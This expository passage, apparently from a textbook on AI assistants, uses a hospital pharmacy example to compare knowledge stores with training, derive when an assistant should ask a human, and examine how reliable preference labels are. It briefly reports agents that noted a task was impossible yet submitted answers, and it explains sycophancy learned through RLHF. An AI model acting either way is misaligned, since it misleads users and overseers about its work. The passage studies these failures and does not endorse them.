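| Speed of update | Available once somebody approves and indexes it, which in CataractBot happens overnight | Available with the next release of the model |
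| Deletion | Remove the entry and any copies | No entry to remove; the surest method is to retrain from a version that never included it |
| Traceability | The answer can cite the pharmacist and the date | Training records may name her, but nothing links a particular answer to her |
| Related questions | The model can apply the text to a new case if the search returns it | The fact may carry over to new wording, or fail to, or affect answers about other drugs |
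| Dependence on search | Complete | None |

The store is weakest in the last row. A nurse who asks "which of tonight's patients will the shortage affect?" needs the kidney rule, but her question may match a stock list better than the April entry. A model that had learned the rule might bring it up, though recall depended heavily on wording in Jang and colleagues' experiments. If the search regularly misses an entry, the easier remedy is to add more of the questions that nurses really ask, or to have the software search several times with different wording.

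The store is clearly the better choice for a fact like this one, because the rule is local, it changed within six months, and a nurse may want to know who approved it. The store is also better for anything confidential, because access to an entry can be restricted, while a fact in the weights cannot be dependably made available to some users and withheld from others. CataractBot's designers kept it away from patient records partly because language models can memorise personal details from their training data and reveal them later.

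Training is better for something stable that should affect many answers, including answers to questions that nobody would think to search for. The pharmacist's preference for stating exceptions first is an example. Another is her sense of which patients are bad candidates for a switch, if she can show it across several hundred cases. Training may also suit general drug knowledge that nurses need constantly and that rarely changes, if the developers check that it doesn't interfere with related facts.

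The two methods combine well if the store holds the facts and training teaches the model how to use them. The model can be trained to cite the person behind an entry, keep to the entry's conditions, and say when the search has found no approved answer. This training doesn't have to change when the committee changes its mind about drug B. AskALCF's results suggest that such training could be valuable, since the assistant ignored most of the relevant facts even when it had the right page.

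A hospital can also put the same fact in both the knowledge store and the model's weights, with the store as the master copy. Developers build the training examples from approved entries and record which entries went into each version of the model. When the committee issues its October protocol, a pharmacist updates the entry that day, and the next training run uses the new text.

Until then, the weights still contain the April rule. If the pharmacist only deleted the entry, a search might return nothing useful and the model could fall back on what it had learned in training. She should therefore replace the entry with the new rule and a note that the old one no longer applies. The developers can check whether the assistant still recommends drug B by testing it with the search switched off.

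## When a system should ask a person

A good knowledge store spares the pharmacist repeat questions, but some questions will always be new. When the nurse asks a new one, the assistant can answer from what it already has or message the pharmacist. A wrong answer could harm a patient, while a message interrupts the pharmacist's other work.

### A threshold for asking

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, in whatever unit the hospital uses to compare harm with staff time. Asking the pharmacist costs 5, and she is wrong 5% of the time. If the assistant's own chance of error is p, the expected costs are

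answering alone: 100 × p

asking: 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10

The assistant should therefore ask when its own chance of error is above 10%. At 30%, asking saves 20 on average. At 4%, asking wastes 6. The general rule is

ask if p > (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error) + expert's chance of error

If an error costs 1,000, the threshold falls to 5.5%. If it costs only 20, the threshold rises to 30%. The threshold never falls below 5%, however much an error costs, because below that point the assistant is more reliable than the pharmacist.

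The burden of asking also changes during the day. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. If a message during a ward round has a burden of 20 instead of 5, the assistant should send it only when its chance of error is above 25%.

This rule treats asking as a single option, but a system usually has several questions it could ask. Decision theorists have compared such options since the 1950s by their "value of information". *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be after a reply, averaged over the possible replies. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking and picks the question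 with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking.

A question has value only if some reply would change what the agent does. Asking the pharmacist whether the committee has approved B could change the assistant's reply to the nurse, but asking who chaired the meeting isn't worth even a few seconds of the pharmacist's time because no answer would affect that reply.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a rule of this kind in REVOIR, an assistant that must infer what a user wants from an ambiguous request. On the ADAPT benchmark, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR but satisfied preferences 44% of the time. REVOIR also did around 6% better than a version that always asked.

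### When the estimate of error is wrong

How well the threshold works depends on how accurately the assistant estimates p. A system is well calibrated if its estimates match its error rates, so that about 4% of the answers it gives a 4% chance of error are wrong. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions and would get 2% of the 800 easy ones and 40% of the 200 hard ones wrong. The table shows the results of applying the 10% threshold to different estimates.

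| Estimated chance of error | What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 2%, hard 40% (correct) | Asks about the hard questions | 3,600 |
| Easy 0.4%, hard 8% (overconfident) | Never asks | 9,600 |
| Easy 12%, hard 50% (underconfident) | Always asks | 10,000 |
| 9.6% for every question | Never asks | 9,600 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence both nearly triple the cost. The overconfident assistant still gives hard questions a higher estimated chance of error than easy ones, so the hospital could compare its estimates with past results and lower the threshold to, say, 2%. The assistant in the last row is harder to fix because it gives every question the same estimate, 9.6%. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, since 9.6% of all its answers would be wrong, but no threshold can separate the hard questions from the easy ones.

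Developers often get an estimate by asking the model for one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to rate a request's uncertainty from 0 to 1 and ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. Because the ratings are not probabilities of error, developers can't use the cost formula to calculate the threshold and have to find it by experiment.

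AHCE, the Minecraft system, needed no estimate because it consulted a person after repeated failures. The pharmacy assistant can't do this because a wrong reply about a drug looks just like a right one when the assistant sends it.

### Deferring and asking

A system that involves a person can hand her the whole case to decide or use her reply as further evidence. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, call the first "learning to defer" and the second "learning to ask". In learning to ask, an "enriched" model receives the expert's reply along with the original data and makes the final decision. Human retrieval is a form of asking, since the assistant still writes the answer.

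Pugnana and colleagues use a small example to show that deferring can be the worse choice. A patient has one of four conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which:

| | History negative | History positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Vital signs normal** | Condition 0 | Condition 2 |
| **Vital signs abnormal** | Condition 1 | Condition 3 |

The machine has only the vital signs, and the expert uses only the history. Each can narrow four conditions to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. A deferral rule based on the vital signs can't do better than 50%, because it can only choose between these two guesses. If the expert tells the machine whether the history is positive, the machine gets every case right.

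The example is extreme because each party has exactly the half that the other lacks, but the nurse's case is fairly similar. The right answer depends on both a patient's kidney result, which the assistant can read, and the committee's rule, which the pharmacist knows.

Pugnana and colleagues also derive the best rule for a system with a limited number of questions. For each case, define

gain = expected loss without the expert's input − expected loss with it

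If the system may ask a person about at most a share β of cases, it should ask only when the gain from asking exceeds a cut-off τ. This cut-off is the lowest value, zero or above, that keeps the system within its limit. With a limit of 10%, the system asks about the tenth of cases with the largest gains, or fewer if asking would help in less than a tenth of cases.

A system should ask a person about the case where a reply would most reduce its chance of error, even if it is more likely to be wrong about another. Suppose it has a 40% chance of error on one question, which a reply would cut to 35%, and a 20% chance on a second, which a reply would cut to 2%. If it can ask only once, it should ask about the second.

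The researchers tested both approaches on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. They used the physicians' recorded opinions to simulate the expert. When the expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. When the expert supplied the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5%.

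The largest gain came when the system consulted the expert on 90% of X-rays. The system beat both the expert and the machine working alone only when it consulted her on at least 95%, which would save very little of her time. The richer input pooled several physicians' opinions, while the bare verdict simulated one person's, so some of the gain may come from consulting more people.

The experiments also show a risk in letting a system ask questions without penalty during training. One version of the system came to rely on the enriched model, and its standard model learned too little to perform well on its own. When the researchers penalized questions during training, accuracy rose by up to about 16% in tests where the system had to handle 90% of cases without help.

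### Agents that do not notice what is missing

These rules help only if a system recognises that it lacks something. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. The tasks come from existing benchmarks, where the instructions contained everything an agent needed.

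Annotators planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick" pit stops. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions. Each blocker had to be realistic, have one correct resolution, and be practically impossible to guess or look up. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information.

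Many blockers show up only after work begins. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

The "human" in HiL-Bench is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the blockers. If the agent's question targets one of them, it returns the prepared answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Ask-F1 then scores the agent's questions:

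precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%.

The table shows the main results. An agent succeeds if at least one of its three attempts is correct.

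| | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Questions per task | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 33.2% |
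| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four blockers. Gemini asked many questions about SQL, but only 36% were relevant. Claude asked the most questions about software, and only 26% were relevant.

The drop in success makes the models' questioning look worse than it was. A task fails if a single blocker remains, so an agent can find most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. Claude resolved 61% of SQL blockers. If a task has four blockers and the agent finds each one independently at that rate, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% Claude achieved.

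Every task in HiL-Bench also calls for at least one question, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions when its instructions were complete. Its simulated human replies immediately and never gives a wrong resolution, but a hospital couldn't expect either from real people.

Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and did not detect that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. Better uncertainty estimates would do little to fix this second kind of failure, because the system has already noted the problem and doesn't act on it.

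Training can make models better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. With four blockers, each new one adds 0.25 to the final reward, so asking raises the expected total if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting one. This is another ask-or-act threshold, but it depends on the rewards rather than the consequences of errors. On 30 held-out tasks in each field, SQL and software, the model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training in either field also helped in the other.

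These results may date quickly. Trinh and colleagues added GPT-5.5 to their results, and it succeeded on 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models still often fail to ask necessary questions when the decision is left to them. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. Limited to five questions, it scored higher than three alternatives with each of four coding agents.

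### Predicting whether help would help

A reply helps only if the agent can use it, so the agent's chance of error alone doesn't show whether it should ask. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models diagnosed patients from initial symptoms, then again after seeing the rest of the history, examination findings and laboratory results. The extra evidence raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 49.8% to 76.5%, but the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, fell from 37.4% to 36.9%. The evidence corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses but made slightly more of them wrong. Because Qwen's initial error rate was over 60%, the 10% threshold would have made it ask every time, for no benefit. The threshold formula should therefore use the system's chance of error after it has received the reply, which may be much higher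 than the expert's.

Kiyani and colleagues define the "value of support" as the probability that help would make the output materially better. They measure failure by the missed-support rate: of the cases where help would have improved the output, the share in which the agent acted alone. They prove that asking whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold keeps this rate below a chosen limit with the fewest requests.

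They tested three models on four tasks. In addition to diagnosis, the models answered questions about tables, with the option of running database queries; planned household chores for a robot, with the option of learning where objects were; and solved competition maths problems, with the option of hints from a stronger model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it decided for itself whether to get help:

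| Task | Cases where help would improve the output | Cases where the model asked | Missed-support rate | Rate if it had asked at random equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Questions about tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Household plans | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Maths | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

The last column is 100% minus the asking rate. It shows that in diagnosis, the model's decisions about when to ask were no better than chance. In maths, the model chose better than chance but asked in 65% of cases to catch the 4% where a hint would have made a difference.

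The researchers' remedy is a separate program that decides when the agent gets help. It scores each case to predict how useful help would be, and always gets help if the score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still gets help occasionally, often 10% of the time, because otherwise it would have no way to learn whether help improves those cases. If help improves one of them, the program lowers the threshold. If help improves a case above the threshold, the program raises the threshold slightly. It also uses these results to improve its scoring.

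At the same missed-support rate as the model itself, one family of learned scores reduced requests in all 12 combinations of model and task, and another in 11. The model's own estimate of whether help would change its answer was an unreliable score. On maths and questions about tables, Gemini gave similar estimates whether or not help would have made a difference, much like the assistant that gave every question 9.6%.

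No person answered questions in any of these experiments. The datasets contained correct answers or plans, so the program could immediately check whether help had improved the output. A hospital would need another method and could count any reply that changed the assistant's answer as useful. Kiyani and colleagues consider this reasonable when the source of help is reliable. The missed-support rate also ignores cases where help makes the answer worse, such as the diagnoses that Qwen got wrong only after seeing more evidence.

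### The queue for one person

So far the penalty for asking has been a fixed number. But if several wards or AI agents send questions to the same pharmacist, each question also delays the ones behind it.

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, called M/M/1. It makes these assumptions:

- Questions arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ.
- One person answers them in order of arrival. The time she spends on each varies randomly around an average (technically, it follows an exponential distribution), so that she can answer μ questions an hour when busy.
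- She does nothing else, nobody withdraws a question, and λ is less than μ.

The average time from sending a question to getting the answer is then 1/(μ − λ). The next table shows this average for a pharmacist who can answer 6 questions an hour.

| Questions per hour | Share of her time taken up | Average time to an answer | Average number of unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
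| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours | 19 |

Increasing the load from 5 questions an hour to 5.7, or 14%, more than triples the wait. Questions arrive in random bursts, and a person who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog from one burst before the next arrives.

An agent that considers only its own wait will greatly underestimate how much waiting its question causes. In this model, one more question adds μ/(μ − λ)² hours of waiting in total. At 5 questions an hour, that is 6 hours, with 1 for the new question and 5 in delays to other questions. At 5.7 questions an hour, the total is about 67 hours, or 20 times the agent's own wait.

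These are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty every morning would not reach the worst of them. A real pharmacist would also answer urgent questions first, handle several messages at once, and stop work at the end of the day. Even with these complications, the threshold for asking should probably rise as the queue grows. If delays to others bring the full cost of a question to 30, the assistant should ask only when its chance of error exceeds 35%.

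### Search, ask or work

An agent that lacks a piece of information often has options besides asking or guessing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can also search existing records or work on another part of the task. In their example, one of a manager's several purchasing agents doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The figure may be in an earlier order, or only the manager may know it.

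Their model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search once, do one unit of work that doesn't need the missing information, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. She is available with a fixed probability in each period and answers at most one question at a time. Meanwhile, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The model assigns a penalty to each unfinished task in every period, and separate penalties to searches, notifications and answers.

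Failed searches make further searching less promising. Let p now stand for the chance that the records contain the information, and α for the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ]

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. In one example, it should ask at once if notifying the manager costs up to 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

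Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask a question immediately when it has other work to do. If the purchasing agent still has shipping costs to calculate, it can ask about the delivery time now and calculate while it waits, whereas a search would take time away from the calculation. If it has nothing left to calculate, it may do better to search first. Letting agents withdraw questions can also make it worthwhile to ask sooner. In one example, this lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, so a developer who judged agents by how rarely they asked would reject the improvement.

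The manager also has to decide which question to answer first. A simple system would give each question a score based on its own urgency and the chance of finding the answer by searching, and then show her the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no score of this kind is always optimal. In their example, the manager is always available and there are three tasks:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
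|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because it is urgent and a short delay does little harm to B. The expected total cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 if she starts with B. Once C joins them, she should start with B, for an expected total cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. B and C will almost certainly need her, but A's agent can probably find its own answer while she deals with B, so she can then turn to C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated for each task separately would put them in the same order both times, which would be wrong in one of the two cases.

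Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the cost of each task as if it were the manager's only one, then adds the extra cost of sharing her for every pair of tasks. Suppose she is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until she answers, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. She should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so the cost of sharing is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

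In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It saved 18.2% on average compared with always asking the most urgent question, 28.7% compared with searching once and then asking, and 30.6% compared with asking in random order.

Most of that 18–31% saving comes from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking, not from coordination. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that makes this choice for each task without considering the others, and the pairwise policy saved only 1.1% on average compared with it. Coordination is more valuable in larger groups than with three or four agents, and with 48 tasks the saving over the uncoordinated policy reached 12.1%.

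A trial in which AI agents chose suppliers from realistic documents is consistent with this. When searches were expensive, coordination saved nothing if the scripted manager was always available, but it saved an average of 11.2% compared with the uncoordinated policy if she was available only a quarter of the time. That average comes from only ten sets of four tasks, and the savings varied widely between sets.

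The agents in this model never act on a guess, so the model can't be used to decide when the pharmacy assistant should accept a 10% chance of error. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the agents guess and accounting for the work they would have to redo after a wrong guess. The researchers also assume the human's answers are always correct. In the cost comparison for drug B, the pharmacist's 5% chance of error made up half the expected cost of asking her, and a long queue of questions could well make her less careful.

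## How reliable human judgements are

The cost comparison for drug B assumed that the pharmacist is wrong 5% of the time. That makes sense for a question of fact, such as what the committee decided, but judgements are harder to mark as right or wrong. Suppose five people compare two replies to the nurse, and three choose the first and two the second. Such a split can have at least four causes, which need different remedies, but developers often treat the two minority labels as noise.

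| Cause | Example | Effect of adding annotators | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Someone misreads a reply or clicks the wrong one | Errors tend to cancel out | Repeat the label and take a vote |
| Different values | One nurse wants a one-line answer and another wants the reasons | The larger group wins | Keep a record of the split, or decide openly whose preference counts |
| Different expertise | Only the pharmacist notices that a reply omits the kidney exception | Non-experts can outvote her | Expert panels, or more weight for reliable annotators |
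| Shared bias | Most people favour the longer reply | The majority becomes more consistent but no more accurate | Clearer instructions, fact-checking, comparisons at equal length |

### Voting

Voting works well against slips. If an odd number n of annotators are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 31%, 36% and 17%. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time.

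If the wrong reply is long and fluent and the correct one is short, each annotator might have only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. The majority would then be right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Adding annotators makes the majority less accurate in this case. With 25 annotators, it would be right 15% of the time, compared with 98% in the first case.

Real data probably mix the two. Suppose annotators are right 82.5% of the time on four out of five pairs, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where something misleads most of them. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of five annotators is now right 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 80%, because a large group will choose wrongly on nearly every misleading pair.

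Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove a similar limit for training. Over K rounds with M sources of labels, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, where ω is the most that any source's choice probabilities can differ, in total, from those of an ideal judge. With 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged. They show that no method can avoid the ω term in the worst case.

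If a developer ignores the bias and pools the labels, the shortfall can be as large as ω√K, so an ω of 20 could lead to a shortfall of about 2,000 instead of 20 (leaving out constants). The theory assumes that one ideal judge exists, which is reasonable for the protocol question but less so for matters of taste.

Working conditions can also bias annotators in the same direction, for example if they all label at the end of a long shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such errors may be correlated across annotators, so a quality check that looks for disagreement won't remove them.

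### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is how often two annotators give an item the same label. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement among their own researchers in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports close to 80% among people on 300 samples. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

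Two people who choose at random between two replies agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means complete agreement, and an α of 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. If both labels are equally common, 73% agreement gives an α of about 0.46, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.67 as too unreliable for drawing conclusions. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Two annotators who each flag a random 5% of replies as dangerous will agree on 90.5% of all replies, but their α is 0.

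For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Inter-rater reliability is low if raters differ in how strict they are or in which items they favour. It can also be low because the items are very similar, which leaves little real variation to detect.

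Agreement statistics don't measure accuracy. If two annotators are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% at both p = 0.7 and p = 0.3. Someone who sees only the agreement rate can't tell whether the annotators are usually right or share a misconception. If independent slips were the only cause of disagreement, and people were right more often than wrong, 73% agreement would mean that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. But 73% agreement could also come from careful annotators with different tastes.

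Asking the same person again helps to separate slips from settled preferences, because only slips should vary between occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) comes close to this test by comparing one annotator's scores on similar prompts, counting two scores as conflicting if they differ by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs in PRISM, a dataset from 2024, and on about a third in PluriHarms, from 2026. Some of the differences may be justified, since the prompts were similar rather than identical. Even so, inconsistency seems to be normal among annotators, and removing a few careless ones would not eliminate it.

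### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts judge reliably in mental health, a field with established professional standards. They wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and compulsions, and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 reply to each. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

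| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
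| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By the usual guidelines, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent, so single ratings had poor reliability on every factor. Ratings deviated most, by an average of 0.60 points, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least, by 0.46 points, for replies about ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but not large.

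The psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and generally passed replies that avoided it. Expert B cared more about whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat. Expert C emphasised cultural context and was the strictest overall.

Their scores for "boundaries" show the effect of these views most clearly. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI system and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

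This pattern can also make α negative. Suppose A gives every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2. They disagree on every reply, but two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would match half the time. Observed disagreement is then twice what chance would produce, and α is −1.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no expert's judgement. More raters would make the average more stable, but it would still blend the views of psychiatrists who require a disclaimer and those who don't. By the standard formula, about 32 psychiatrists like these would raise the ICC for boundaries to 0.75.

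Some of the disagreement looks easier to settle than they suggest. A and C would presumably agree on whether a reply contains a reminder that it comes from an AI system. Whether it should contain one is a policy question that somebody can decide and write into the instructions. Splitting the factor into these two questions would not remove the difference in values, but that difference would no longer be mistaken for a measurement of quality.

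The results may also overstate the problem for RLHF, which usually collects comparisons. Even if C is stricter than A about every reply, they can still agree on which of two replies is better. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from slips. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later treat C's high averages on the two harm factors, both above 4.7, as a sign that C saw more harm. The experiment had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that experts can disagree this much but not how often they do.

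### Weighting annotators and preserving disagreement

When a question has one right answer, votes from people who are more likely to find it should count for more. If errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the voter's probability of being right. An annotator who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, so she outvotes seven such annotators.

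A reward model can do something similar without knowing anyone's accuracy in advance. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley-Terry model that give each annotator a reliability β, the same quantity as in the stop-button formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

For the two drafts with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, an annotator with a β of 3 chooses the higher-scoring draft 92% of the time, and one with a β of 0.25 chooses it 55% of the time. Training estimates the scores and the β values together, so choices from unreliable annotators have less influence. Newer versions let β vary with the subject, since a pharmacist may judge drug advice well but poetry no better than most people do.

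This approach can mistake an annotator with unusual values for a careless one. If Expert C labelled alongside twenty people who shared A's view, the model might give C a low β and largely ignore the demand for a disclaimer. Personalised reward models avoid this by learning different scores for different people or groups. The developer then has to choose whether to aim for an average, a group's preference or an individual's, which Liu and colleagues consider the central statistical problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and research that treats the choice of how to combine preferences as an ethical one.

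Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models to preserve disagreement among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer the shorter of two replies, a single reward model still has to rank one reply above the other, as if everybody agreed. They instead give each model a weight, so that models with about 70% of the total weight rank the short reply higher. They measure error as the average squared gap between the share of annotators who prefer a reply and the share of model weight that ranks it higher. For this pair, a single model that ranks the short reply higher has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

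The number of reward models needed to keep this error below a chosen level ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. In experiments, small sets of reward models had a lower error than the best possible single reward model. Developers can train one policy on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice is fine for writing stories but a poor way to answer someone in crisis. The method also treats every disagreement as a real difference in preference. If the other 30% had misread the short reply, one of the reward models might learn to reproduce their mistake.

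For expert panels, Jafari and colleagues recommend checking the reliability of ratings separately for each factor and averaging them only where reliability is adequate. They also recommend that experts state their approach before they start, so that the standard behind each rating is clear. Strong disagreement about a reply could then trigger human review or more cautious behaviour from the system. These steps are unnecessary for drug B, where the committee has already decided, but they would suit the question of how bluntly the assistant should warn a nurse about a risky substitution.

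### Length, confidence and agreement

Preserving disagreement doesn't correct biases that most annotators share. A familiar example is a preference for longer text, which accounted for part of the gain in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists confidence bias, in which annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer, and drift in an annotator's standards over time. Its suggested remedies include fact-checking, expert labels, periodic audits and evaluations that control for length.

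People may also favour replies that agree with the user. A model that learns to agree when it should correct the user is called sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behaviour in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. They fitted a statistical model to predict which of two replies the annotator preferred, using 23 features of each pair. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

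Training can amplify a slight preference in human judgements. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and annotators choose that one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the KL penalty has a β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that wrote the two replies equally often before training would write the agreeing one 88% of the time afterwards.

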